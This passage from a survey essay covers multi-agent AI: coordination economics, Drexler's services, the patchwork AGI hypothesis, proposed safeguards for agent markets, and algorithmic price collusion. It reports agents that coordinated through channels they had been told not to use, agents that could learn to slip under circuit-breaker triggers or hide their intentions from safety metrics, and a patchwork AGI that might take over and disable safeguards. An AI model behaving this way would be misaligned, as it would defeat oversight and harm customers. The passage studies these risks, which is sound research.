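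The best group size also depends on what one measures. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development tests, each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. But the total cost rose with every added agent, and tokens per agent don't show which group built the best website.

### Coordination as a separate skill

Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, treat the ability to work with others as distinct from the ability to do a task. Theirs is an economic model of firms whose workers can be people or AI agents, and they stress that its scenarios are not forecasts. In their opening example, output per worker in a firm with m workers is

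L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

Here L is competence, the workers' skill at the tasks themselves, and c is their ability to coordinate. The second factor is the benefit of dividing up the work, which soon levels off. When c is below 1, the third factor gets smaller as the firm grows, because each worker has more colleagues to keep up with. Output per worker is highest at a size of

m* = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

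The best size is 6 workers when c = 0.75, between 16 and 17 when c = 0.9, and about 57 when c = 0.97. If c exceeds 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, so there is no best size. Making every worker twice as competent doubles output but doesn't make a larger group worthwhile, because L doesn't appear in this formula.

Under these assumptions, models could become excellent at mathematics or programming without getting any better at working in large groups. Anthropic's game experiment fits this view fairly well, since Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are strong programmers but mostly did not work in each other's files. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models scored higher in every design, but the models' individual competence alone could explain that.

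Imas and colleagues think copies of a model might eventually coordinate better than people do, because the copies have identical training, can pass on an entire working document without summarising it, and have no careers to protect. For now, though, they consider AI models "fairly poor at coordinating". They cite research in which adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer.

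Training agents together may not solve the problem. Imas and colleagues report, citing the interview with Brown, that agents trained this way readily settle into working independently. They call this a local minimum, a solution that every small change makes worse, even though a much better one exists further away. This could happen because an agent that writes a helpful message early in training uses tokens on it and gains nothing if the others haven't yet learned to use such messages. Training would then reward agents for ignoring each other. This is a second-hand report without published measurements, so it isn't clear how often the problem occurs or whether OpenAI has since solved it.

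### Different specialists or copies of the best generalist?

The example from Imas and colleagues also shows when a mixed team should win. They give each worker a coding score and a writing score, and define competence as the harmonic mean of the team's average scores a and b:

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

A coder that scores 9 on coding and 1 on writing has a competence of only 1.8, as does a writer with the reverse scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5. A generalist that scores 4 on both has a competence of 4, which is higher than either specialist's alone. A team of its copies also has a competence of 4, so the mixed team does better if both teams coordinate equally well. A generalist that scores 6 on both would outperform the mixed team. The case for specialists depends on how large their advantage is, and it gets weaker as general-purpose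 models improve.

A mixed team may also make more varied mistakes. If a reviewer misses 20% of the errors in a document, a second copy of it that misses the same errors adds nothing. A weaker reviewer that misses 30%, but independently of the first, would reduce the share that both miss to 6% (0.2 × 0.3).

Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that combined stronger and weaker models on web research, some with models from one company and some with models from several. With an orchestrator, these mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model. In debates without an orchestrator, they scored 2 points higher, but Kim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the stronger model.

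In one exception, a weak Claude orchestrator directing strong Claude agents scored 42%, compared with 32% when the orchestrator was strong too. Similar combinations of OpenAI's or Google's models did worse than their all-strong teams. In centralised groups from all three companies, strong agents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. HuggingGPT's results collapsed with a weak orchestrator, which suggested the opposite, but its specialists couldn't plan for themselves.

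These mixed teams all combined different general-purpose models and included no narrow systems. Most of the models had probably learned from similar text, so they may share many blind spots. HuggingGPT used specialists, but its tests compared orchestrators with one another, not the whole system with a single model that could do everything. In robotics, the closest comparison favoured the generalist, since one π0.7 model performed about as well as each of several specialists, although it had learned partly from their recordings.

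No published test seems to have compared a team of narrow systems with copies of a leading general-purpose model. Which does better probably depends on the job. If the general-purpose model already does every part well, specialists may reduce the cost but are unlikely to improve the result much. If one part is predicting the shape of a protein, a single agent that can call AlphaFold will probably do better than a thousand copies without access to it.

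## Could general ability arise from a network of specialists?

A network of specialists could in principle do everything people routinely do. It would need a member for each kind of task, a way to choose among the members and a way to combine their work. No one seems to have built such a network out of narrow systems. Existing networks consist mostly of general-purpose models.

### Drexler's services

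Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gave the most detailed account of how such a network might work. Drexler proposed describing AI by the services it provides, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. A broad service combines narrower ones, and coordinating them is itself a service. Many writers at the time instead imagined advanced AI as a single agent that would improve its own software and pursue its own goals.

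Each service does a bounded job. A translation service receives a text, returns a translation and stops. It might need deep knowledge of history or chemistry to translate well, but Drexler argues that training it for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge to the translation.

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks are close together, and each service as a tile that covers part of it. Software could match tasks to services in the way that online shops match customers to products. It would turn the request into a vector q and compare it with a stored vector k for each service:

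similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and usually close to 0 when they are unrelated. For example, using invented numbers, a request to label a photograph of Mars might score 0.9 with a service for desert scenes, 0.6 with one for street scenes and 0.1 with a Go program, so the software would choose the desert service. Drexler cites a search algorithm that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

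Some tasks would fall between the specialties of existing services. Drexler proposes filling these gaps with services that build new services. For example, if no existing service can read water meters from photographs, a development service could train one. The first customer would have to wait and pay for the training, but later customers wouldn't. If the known training methods failed, slower and more expensive systems could do AI research.

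Drexler concludes that an integrated set of services that can keep extending itself is already general AI, even though it isn't a single agent. His argument depends on the services being able to extend themselves, because a fixed set would fail at the first task nobody had planned for. He warns that such a system could help people with bad intentions, and says researchers need to study when a set of services might begin to behave like an agent.

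### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on Drexler's model but are more worried about it. In their patchwork AGI hypothesis, general ability first appears in a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. Such a network could form without anyone intending it, and people might not recognise it immediately.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of AI agents that can do financial analysis although no single agent can. To produce a financial report, Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

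This shows how agents can divide up a job, but it is a weak case for specialists. The four agents differ mainly in their tools, and a current general-purpose model that could search, read documents and run code could probably write the whole report. Dividing the work may still improve the report, as it improved results in Kim and colleagues' tests of financial analysis, but the agents in those tests were general-purpose models.

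Tomašev and colleagues expect some of the differences between agents to come from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and controls the order of its steps. Scaffolding designed for tax returns may make an agent better at tax returns and worse at everything else. But the model inside is still general-purpose, so a developer could turn the agent into a generalist by replacing the scaffolding.

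The economic argument for a patchwork is that leading models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will choose cheaper agents that are good enough. Tomašev and colleagues think specialists may stay slightly cheaper even if leading models become much less expensive. Whether businesses would save money also depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a specialist costs s per task and succeeds with probability p, a reliable check costs v, and a general-purpose model redoes the failures at a price of g. The average cost is

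s + v + (1 − p)g

Using a specialist first, and the general-purpose model only when the specialist fails a check, is cheaper on average than always using the general-purpose model if s + v is less than pg. Here s, v and g are the prices of the specialist, the check and the general-purpose model, and p is the specialist's success rate. With invented prices of $0.10 for the specialist, $0.05 for the check and $1 for the general-purpose model, and a success rate of 80%, the average is $0.35 instead of $1. If both models become 20 times cheaper but the check still costs $0.05, using the specialist first costs $0.065 on average, more than the $0.05 for the general-purpose model alone.

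*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 each year since 2023. Specialists are therefore most likely to remain worthwhile for jobs whose results are very cheap to check.

Specialists also have to be easy to connect. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that protocols such as MCP and A2A may matter as much to general ability as the agents' own skills. If connecting agents remains difficult, the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later. If it becomes very easy, the network could grow faster than its safeguards. A new orchestrator could also increase general ability suddenly by making better use of existing agents. So far, though, MCP mostly connects general-purpose models to ordinary software.

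People could supply abilities that the agents lack. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this might seem to make the idea trivial, because AI with human help can already do a great deal, but they think the important question is who sets the goals. If the agents choose the objective, coordinate the work and hire people only for narrow jobs, such as an expert opinion or a physical delivery, the network still counts as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. Such a network could emerge without better robots. It would also be hard to oversee, since a courier might not know what a delivery was for.

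### Would a set of experts count as general?

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) argues that a large enough set of experts would be generally intelligent even if nothing unified them. He calls this an "archipelago of experts". He is responding to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who think intelligence means doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse-square law, which describes gravity, electric forces and sound with one mathematical form. They distinguish this kind of understanding from "vast assemblages of diverse calculators".

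Kilov replies that people also rely mostly on large stores of specific knowledge. In one experiment he describes, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that arrived along different roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version, nobody told participants that the story was relevant, and only 3 of 15 found the solution. In another version, the researchers told them to use the story, and everyone found it.

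Experts often transfer their skills poorly as well. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and expert bridge players found it harder than novices to adapt to arbitrary rule changes. Kilov says that if we call these people intelligent, we should say the same of a system with millions of narrow modules, such as one for diagnosing eye diseases and another for reading legal documents.

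If AGI means the ability to do the range of tasks people routinely do, Kilov is right that a network of specialists that could do them all would qualify. But his evidence comes from people, who have much more in common than his modules would. A radiologist who can't find Waldo still understands the request, and a neurologist who is bad at diagnosing heart conditions can send the patient to a cardiologist. Kilov imagines only "tenuous bridges" between the modules, so it isn't clear what would send each task to the right one. He also thinks current language models already work as vast assemblages of specialised patterns. If so, a single model can combine many specialised abilities, and his argument gives no particular reason to expect a network of separate systems.

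### From the parts to the whole

A network may be able to do each part of a job and still fail at the whole. Suppose a landlord asks a network of narrow services to deal with damp in a flat. An image classifier recognises mould, a contract reader finds the repair clause and a booking service orders a contractor. The tenant had already written in a Portuguese email that her son has asthma, so the contractor shouldn't use the usual chemical spray. A translation service put the email into English and stopped, as Drexler's services are supposed to do. Unless another component stores that fact and connects it to the booking, the contractor will bring the spray.

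In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) writes that "Capability is not coordination". Chang is discussing mainly language models, and argues that they need a further layer to select the relevant abilities, check answers against the reasoning behind them, keep track of earlier commitments and decide when to revise or refuse. A network of specialists would need all of this too.

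One of Chang's experiments shows why handovers are risky. After only two examples that used a minus sign to mean addition, every leading model tested answered 11 to "8 − 3". When the examples fitted several rules, some models answered 23 to "15 − 8" and others answered 70. Two members of a network could likewise interpret an ambiguous message differently.

Choosing the right member is also difficult. Drexler's method finds the service closest to a request, but even the closest one may be unable to do the task. A network that always uses the best match will assign the task anyway, just as the dog-breed classifier names a breed when shown a teapot. The network needs a minimum similarity score, below which it looks for help elsewhere. Setting the minimum too high will waste money on building services the network doesn't need, and setting it too low will send work to services that can't do it.

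New tasks are probably the hardest problem. A development service could learn to read water meters because the job has clear inputs and outputs and plenty of examples. It would have much more trouble with a task that arises only once, such as settling a dispute between two particular neighbours. Training a separate service for every combination of skills isn't practical, since a hundred specialists can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

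A general-purpose orchestrator could help with all of these problems. It could keep the tenant's email in its context, work out why asthma matters and tell the contractor. But much of the network's generality would then come from one member. HuggingGPT, an early example, depended heavily on its orchestrator. This makes a network of purely narrow systems look much less likely to reach AGI, though a patchwork AGI remains possible because an orchestrator can be broad without being an AGI itself.

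### Have general-purpose models absorbed the specialists?

The main opposing view is that one general-purpose model will learn to do the specialists' jobs, leaving little for a network of them to add. Events since 2019 mostly support this view. That year, Drexler wrote that "Generality is a challenge, not a default". He pointed out that separate neural networks recognised faces, classified images, translated languages and played Go, and he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. A month later, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. Single models now combine language and vision, and robot models are also becoming more general.

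In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo called Drexler's ideas important but doubted many of his conclusions. Four years later, Drexler said that language models had developed very differently from anything he had expected, though he thought his abstract model still fitted well.

That defence has some merit. An agent that writes and trains a small image classifier provides the service of developing new services, and agents regularly call other programs for jobs that the agents themselves do badly. Drexler also noticed that a translation network with thousands of small internal "experts" learned to divide the work among them. Large models can use the same design, but their experts are parts of one model, so nobody can use them separately or connect them in a new way.

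Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still consider systems of agents a likely route to AGI, partly because no single model leads on every benchmark. But the leaders are often rival general-purpose models, which is a reason to combine generalists rather than narrow systems. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious about specialisation, which they call "often superficial" in today's groups of AI agents, for example when copies of a generalist have different prompts. They write that groups often gain efficiency by working in parallel, and they leave open whether this will change. The essay *AGIs as collectives* describes a population of fairly similar members, each generally intelligent and able to fill several roles. The large groups of identical agents that companies ran in 2026 resemble this population more than they resemble Drexler's services.

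Differences in access may last longer than differences in skill. A hospital's agent can read patient records and a bank's agent can move money, even if both run the same model. A better model wouldn't remove this difference, because it depends on permission. A patchwork AGI is therefore still plausible, but its members would probably be general-purpose models with different tools, data and authority.

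### When a group decides differently from its members

Genewein and colleagues consider a later stage, in which each agent is already about as intelligent as a typical person. A group of these agents might become a "group agent", such as a fully automated company, with beliefs and aims that differ from its members'. They see this as one possible route to artificial superintelligence, which by their standard would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem.

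The specialists could work as a market, with agents responding to prices, or they could have central management. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because a chief executive can't talk to everyone. An AI chief executive could in principle exchange messages with every worker, so a large company might need far fewer layers.

A simple vote can give a group beliefs of its own. Suppose three agents must decide whether to approve a loan, and the rules require the applicant to have both a reliable income and adequate security.

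| | Is the income reliable? | Is the security adequate? | Grant the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote directly on the loan, the group refuses it, because two of the three would refuse, but if they vote on each condition and then apply the rule, the group grants it. Anyone who tested the agents separately would also need to know the voting procedure to predict the group's decision.

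### How could anyone recognise a patchwork AGI?

A company can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork might have no release date and no single owner. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of abilities. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that groups complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of agents ("intelligence cores") form and exchange a lot of information. General ability might develop gradually, so overseers would need to follow trends as well as set thresholds.

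Whether an agent can solve a task alone depends partly on its tools. Agent B in the financial example might be able to write the whole report if it could run code. To test whether cooperation adds ability, a researcher should therefore give the best single agent the same tools and budget as the group. A regulator would have a different concern, because a network that can carry out a cyberattack is dangerous even if one well-equipped agent could do the same.

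Testers also have to specify which tasks count. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves this with a short theorem. Let Π(τ_j, A) be the performance of system A on task j, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let μ be the mix of tasks it faces. Across all possible mixes, the lowest average performance is the system's performance on its worst task:

min_μ E_μ[Π(τ, A)] = min_j Π(τ_j, A)

The least favourable mix of tasks for a network consists entirely of its worst task, so a network that does 999 of 1,000 tasks perfectly and fails the last one scores zero on that mix. The same network averages 99.9% if all the tasks are equally common. A claim that a network is AGI is therefore incomplete without a list of the tasks and how often each comes up.

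Testing every combination of agents is impractical because twenty agents can form 1,048,555 groups of two or more (2²⁰ − 21). *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes that checking each agent does not assure the safety of the whole system. *Institutional AI* (2026) likewise says that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default".

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) compares the spread of behaviour among agents to that of a disease. Suppose each agent that uses a forbidden shortcut leads two others to copy it. One case then leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round. If each agent instead leads an average of 0.5 others to copy it, the expected total is two cases. The same agents could produce either result depending on how many others see their work, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

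### Proposed safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose controlled markets in which agents could trade services. Protection would come in four layers: the rules of the market, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The main measures include the following:

- Gateways would separate the market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. People would approve outputs before they affected the outside world.
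- Each agent would have a cryptographic identity linked to a verified legal owner. This would also apply to agents created by other agents.
- A permanent log would record transactions and decisions. Each entry would contain a code computed from the previous one, so that auditors could detect later changes.
- Agents would deposit money before taking on high-risk jobs, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently.
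- Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity after a warning sign, such as a sudden rise in transactions.
- Monitoring software would search the network for intelligence cores and suspicious patterns of trade.

Tomašev and colleagues think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret a model's internal processes. They also expect the layers to compensate for each other's failures, if those failures are largely unrelated. If each of four layers independently missed one harmful act in ten, the four together would miss one in 10,000. But if 5% of harmful acts happened outside the market and no layer caught them, the overall miss rate would be about 500 times as high.

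The proposal would also be expensive. A market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, and every channel that lets them do this could also let them cause harm. Human approval is practical only at low volumes. If agents produced a million outputs a day and each took a minute to check, the market would need about 2,100 people working eight-hour days. Safety checks could also make agents slower and more expensive, so customers might choose less safe competitors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but this works only if customers will pay more for safety.

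Enforcement would be difficult even inside the market. Agents might learn to stay just below the level that triggers a circuit breaker, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* warns that in the long run a safety metric would probably produce agents that are better at hiding their intentions, and calls formal verification of these systems "practically impossible". Monitoring can still be useful without a proof of safety, just as banks catch fraud without proving that every customer is honest.

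*Institutional AI* says a problem can spread through a network until correcting individual agents no longer restores the network to normal, so overseers might have to stop the whole system. Somebody would need the power to do that, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could take control of the central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

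Agents already work on the open internet, outside these markets, which is a more immediate problem. Tomašev and colleagues designed their framework for future networks and acknowledge that many of its measures still need to be developed. Owners who dislike the rules could run their agents in countries with looser ones, so countries would have to agree on common standards.

Some of the measures could work without a closed market. Banks could refuse payments from agents without a verified owner, and courts could hold owners liable for what their agents do. This would make it harder for an anonymous agent to buy services or hire people, but it wouldn't stop two such agents from exchanging messages on an ordinary website.

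## Can narrow systems collude without communicating?

Narrow AI systems can collude without exchanging messages, at least in simulated markets. The clearest evidence comes from pricing programs, which only choose a price for a product. Pairs of these programs have learned to keep prices high although nobody told them to. This collusion costs customers money but benefits the companies that run the programs.

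Competition normally holds prices down. If two cafés both charge €4 for similar coffee, either can attract some of the other's customers by charging €3.80. Prices fall to the competitive price, where neither café could earn more by changing its own price. If one person owned both cafés, the most profitable price, called the monopoly price, would be higher, because undercutting would only move customers from one café to the other.

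### Two programs that see only prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market with two firms, each with its own pricing program. The programs chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. In each round, both chose at the same time, then saw the two prices and their own profit. Each program's only goal was to maximise its firm's long-run profit. It had no information about how customers would react, and it remembered only the previous period's prices.

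The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program had a table with a row for every pair of prices that the firms could have charged last time (15 × 15 = 225) and a column for every price it could charge next. Each of the 3,375 entries estimated how much profit that choice would bring, now and later. In every period, the program did the following:

1. It found the row for last period's prices. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes chose at random to gather information.
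2. It received its profit and saw the other firm's price.
3. It took the highest estimate in the new row, multiplied it by 0.95 because that profit would come later, and added it to the profit it had just received.
4. It moved the old estimate part of the way towards this total. In the main experiment, it moved 15% of the way.

The programs chose at random less often over time. A session ended when neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods. Both programs used the same method, but each had its own table and learned only from its own profits. They were also very narrow, since the table is useless for anything except setting this price.

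### How much they colluded

Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means that the firms earn no more than they would under competition, and a gain of 1 (or 100%) means that they earn as much as a monopoly. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used the same market with quantities multiplied by 100. On that scale, each firm earns 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. If the firms earn an average of 32 each, the profit gain is

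(32 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 9.71 / 11.46 ≈ 0.85

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, and the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Giving one firm much lower costs than the other reduced it only to 71%. When a firm entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60%.

### Why high prices can last

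A simpler market with only two prices, high and low, shows why a firm might not undercut its rival. Suppose each firm earns 3 per period while both prices are high. A firm that undercuts earns 5 in that period. After that, its rival always charges the low price, and both firms earn 1 per period.

Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a firm gives to next period's profit compared with this period's. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today, and the same profit a period later is worth 0.81. The two options are worth:

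- keeping the price high: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- undercutting: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the price high is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 30 and undercutting is worth 14. With a discount factor of 0.3, undercutting is worth more, about 5.4 compared with 4.3. A shorter punishment deters only more patient firms. If prices recover after two periods of punishment, the discount factor has to be at least 0.62 for the threat to deter undercutting.

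This condition shows that high prices can last, but not that two programs starting from nothing will learn to charge them. Calvano and colleagues tested whether their programs' behaviour depended on the weight given to future profits, as the theory predicts. In their market, the threshold discount factor with permanent punishment is about 0.4. The profit gain was over 80% with the usual discount factor of 0.95, but only 16% with a discount factor of 0.35. Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore couldn't respond to a price cut, also earned little more than the competitive profit.

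### What happened after a price cut

Once the programs had settled on their prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to charge less for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program lowered its price to about 1.54 on average (the competitive price was 1.47), however large the first cut had been. Both programs then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods.

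The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and typically reduced the discounted profit of the firm that made it by 3–4%. After a small cut, the program that made it usually cut its price further as soon as it could choose again. A program drifting back to its usual price would have raised it. Cutting further makes sense if the program had learned that its rival was about to cut too.

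Some theory supports this pattern. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes a proof that Q-learners with one period of memory can reach a cooperative rule called "win-stay, lose-shift" in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game much like the two-price market above. Under this rule, each player repeats a choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one. After one player cheats, both do badly for a round and then return to cooperating.

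### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied these stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had detailed price data but no record of which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices.

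Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article with the same main title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed sharply within four weeks. The measures included how many times a day the station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to competitors. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

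Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on one station's manager. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%.

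Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate for two-station markets was 28% in Assad and colleagues' 2020 draft and 38% in their 2021 draft.

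According to the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. This looks a lot like the punishment in the simulations.

The study still can't show that independent programs learned to collude. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely used in Germany. If competing stations used the same software supplier, prices could have risen because of shared data or the supplier's own pricing rules. Fast software could also have made price cuts less attractive, even if no program had learned to punish them. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, by Brown and MacKay, shows that this can happen in theory if all firms use software that changes prices very often.

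The German result may not apply elsewhere either. In Sweden, only a few petrol stations used AI between 2021 and 2023, and their average margins were somewhat lower when they did.

### Language models as price-setters

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning programs with two agents running GPT-4. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents couldn't message each other, and their instructions didn't mention that the competitor was a computer. Both were copies of a general-purpose model, so the experiment is weaker evidence about narrow systems, but it does show how a pricing system can behave without training in its market.

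Each session lasted only 300 periods, but the agents reached prices well above the competitive level. Their profits depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Both versions asked for the highest possible long-run profit. Agents whose instructions repeated the importance of profit earned nearly as much as a monopoly would. Those whose instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more earned an average profit of 28.6, a gain of 55%.

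The agents' notes help explain this. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues then returned to earlier points in the sessions and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. On average, the agent set prices higher by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and production cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. This experiment is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons don't always explain its choices.

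In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average profit was 27.19, a gain of 43%. That is about half the gain of the Q-learning programs, but it took hundreds of periods instead of hundreds of thousands.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that prices were 36% higher with three patient agents, but only 11% higher with four and 3% higher with five. Agents with short-sighted goals set competitive prices. But Fish and colleagues found that telling agents to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference, so the effect of a particular instruction is hard to predict.

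Mixing different kinds of system can also prevent collusion. When *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* paired language models with Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 periods. The paper's explanation is that the Q-learning programs couldn't interpret the language models' attempts to cooperate. Slow learning may also be part of the reason, since 1,000 periods is very short for Q-learning. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a faster-learning program that exploited a Q-learning program instead of colluding with it.

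### Would it take a century?

The most obvious objection to the Q-learning results is that the programs took so long to settle, an average of 850,000 periods with middling settings. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that prices in the German petrol study changed about once an hour. At that rate, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. German margins began to rise after about a year, or roughly 8,800 hours, so the stations' software can't simply have repeated what happened in the simulation.

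Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise long before their programs settled, and that a company could train its program in a simulation before using it. They tested the second idea by giving trained programs new partners. The profit gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned worked only with its old partner. The new pairs then recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original time, though this could still take several years at a petrol station.

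Faster methods weaken the objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that a more advanced type of program learned collusive pricing much sooner than basic Q-learning in some runs, and language models need no training in the market. Slow learning is therefore a good reason to doubt that basic Q-learning causes collusion in shops, but not to doubt that newer systems could.

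The results may also depend on how the programs explore. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites research in which Q-learning programs did not collude if they made enough random choices. Calvano and colleagues tried many rates of exploration, but in every case the exploration eventually faded away. A real company might want its program to keep experimenting, because costs and customers change. The review also describes collusion breaking down when programs were moved from the environment they trained in to a different market. It finds little evidence that companies use Q-learning to set prices.

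### Collusion or poor learning?

Programs can also charge high prices because they have learned badly. A program that rarely tries lower prices may never discover that undercutting would be more profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes programs that reached high prices when their exploration was limited, even though they stored too little information to threaten each other. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning programs can get stuck at high prices forever without punishing each other for price cuts.

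Calvano and colleagues have good evidence that poor learning wasn't the main cause of high prices in their own experiment. If it were, prices should have stayed high when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to the future, but they didn't. In about half of the sessions in the main experiment, neither program could have done better given what the other was doing. Across all sessions, the programs earned on average only 0.2% less profit than they could have. Their response to forced price cuts is also hard to explain as a mistake.

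Customers pay the same high price whether or not firms coordinate, so some economists call any such result collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the word in this broad sense but warns against confusing high prices with firms jointly sustaining them. The difference matters when asking whether AI systems coordinate, because two programs stuck at high prices by accident aren't adjusting to each other.

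### What a shared market can replace

Most connected AI systems need a channel and a shared format. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the market provided both, because each program could see the other's price as a number it could use. Neither needed an orchestrator, because each learned to respond to the other.

People sometimes use prices in the same way. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes how a leading retailer in Melbourne signalled a coming increase by raising prices at a few stations first, then waited for competitors to match before going further.

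Blocking messages between AI systems doesn't guarantee that they will act independently, since they may still see the effects of each other's actions. Collusion is also difficult for a regulator to prove when there are no messages to find. *Learning to Charge More* notes that coordination without communication is generally lawful. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain suspicious programs and test them in simulated markets, which they can't do with human managers. A test only for punishment would miss programs that had become stuck at high prices.

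The programs could coordinate only on pricing, because their only action was choosing one of 15 prices. They had no way to hide records, resist a shutdown or get help from a warehouse robot. They learned to coordinate because they repeatedly affected each other's profits in the same market. A translation program and a factory arm don't affect each other this way, and connecting both to the internet wouldn't change that. General-purpose agents are less limited because they can send each other messages about almost anything.

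The pricing programs also never worked against the companies that ran them. Their goal was to earn as much as possible for those companies, and high prices served that goal. If a company wanted low prices to attract new customers, it could change the goal or set a maximum price, and nothing in these experiments suggests the program would resist.

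## Have AI agents coordinated over the internet without being told to?

AI agents have coordinated over networks without being told to. In two cases in 2026, OpenAI had set agents to work separately, but they found places to leave messages and used them to share answers and divide up work. Unlike the pricing programs, which could only respond to each other's prices, these agents could write to each other about anything. They were instances of a few general-purpose models from one company, and most had similar tasks. The evidence for two other well-known stories of machines coordinating is much weaker.

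### Robots in a showroom and agents on Moltbook

In November 2024, a security-camera video from a Shanghai showroom spread around the world. In it, a small robot called Erbai rolls in at night and asks the larger robots whether they are working overtime. One answers that it never gets off work and has no home. Erbai tells it to come home, and soon a dozen robots follow Erbai towards the door.

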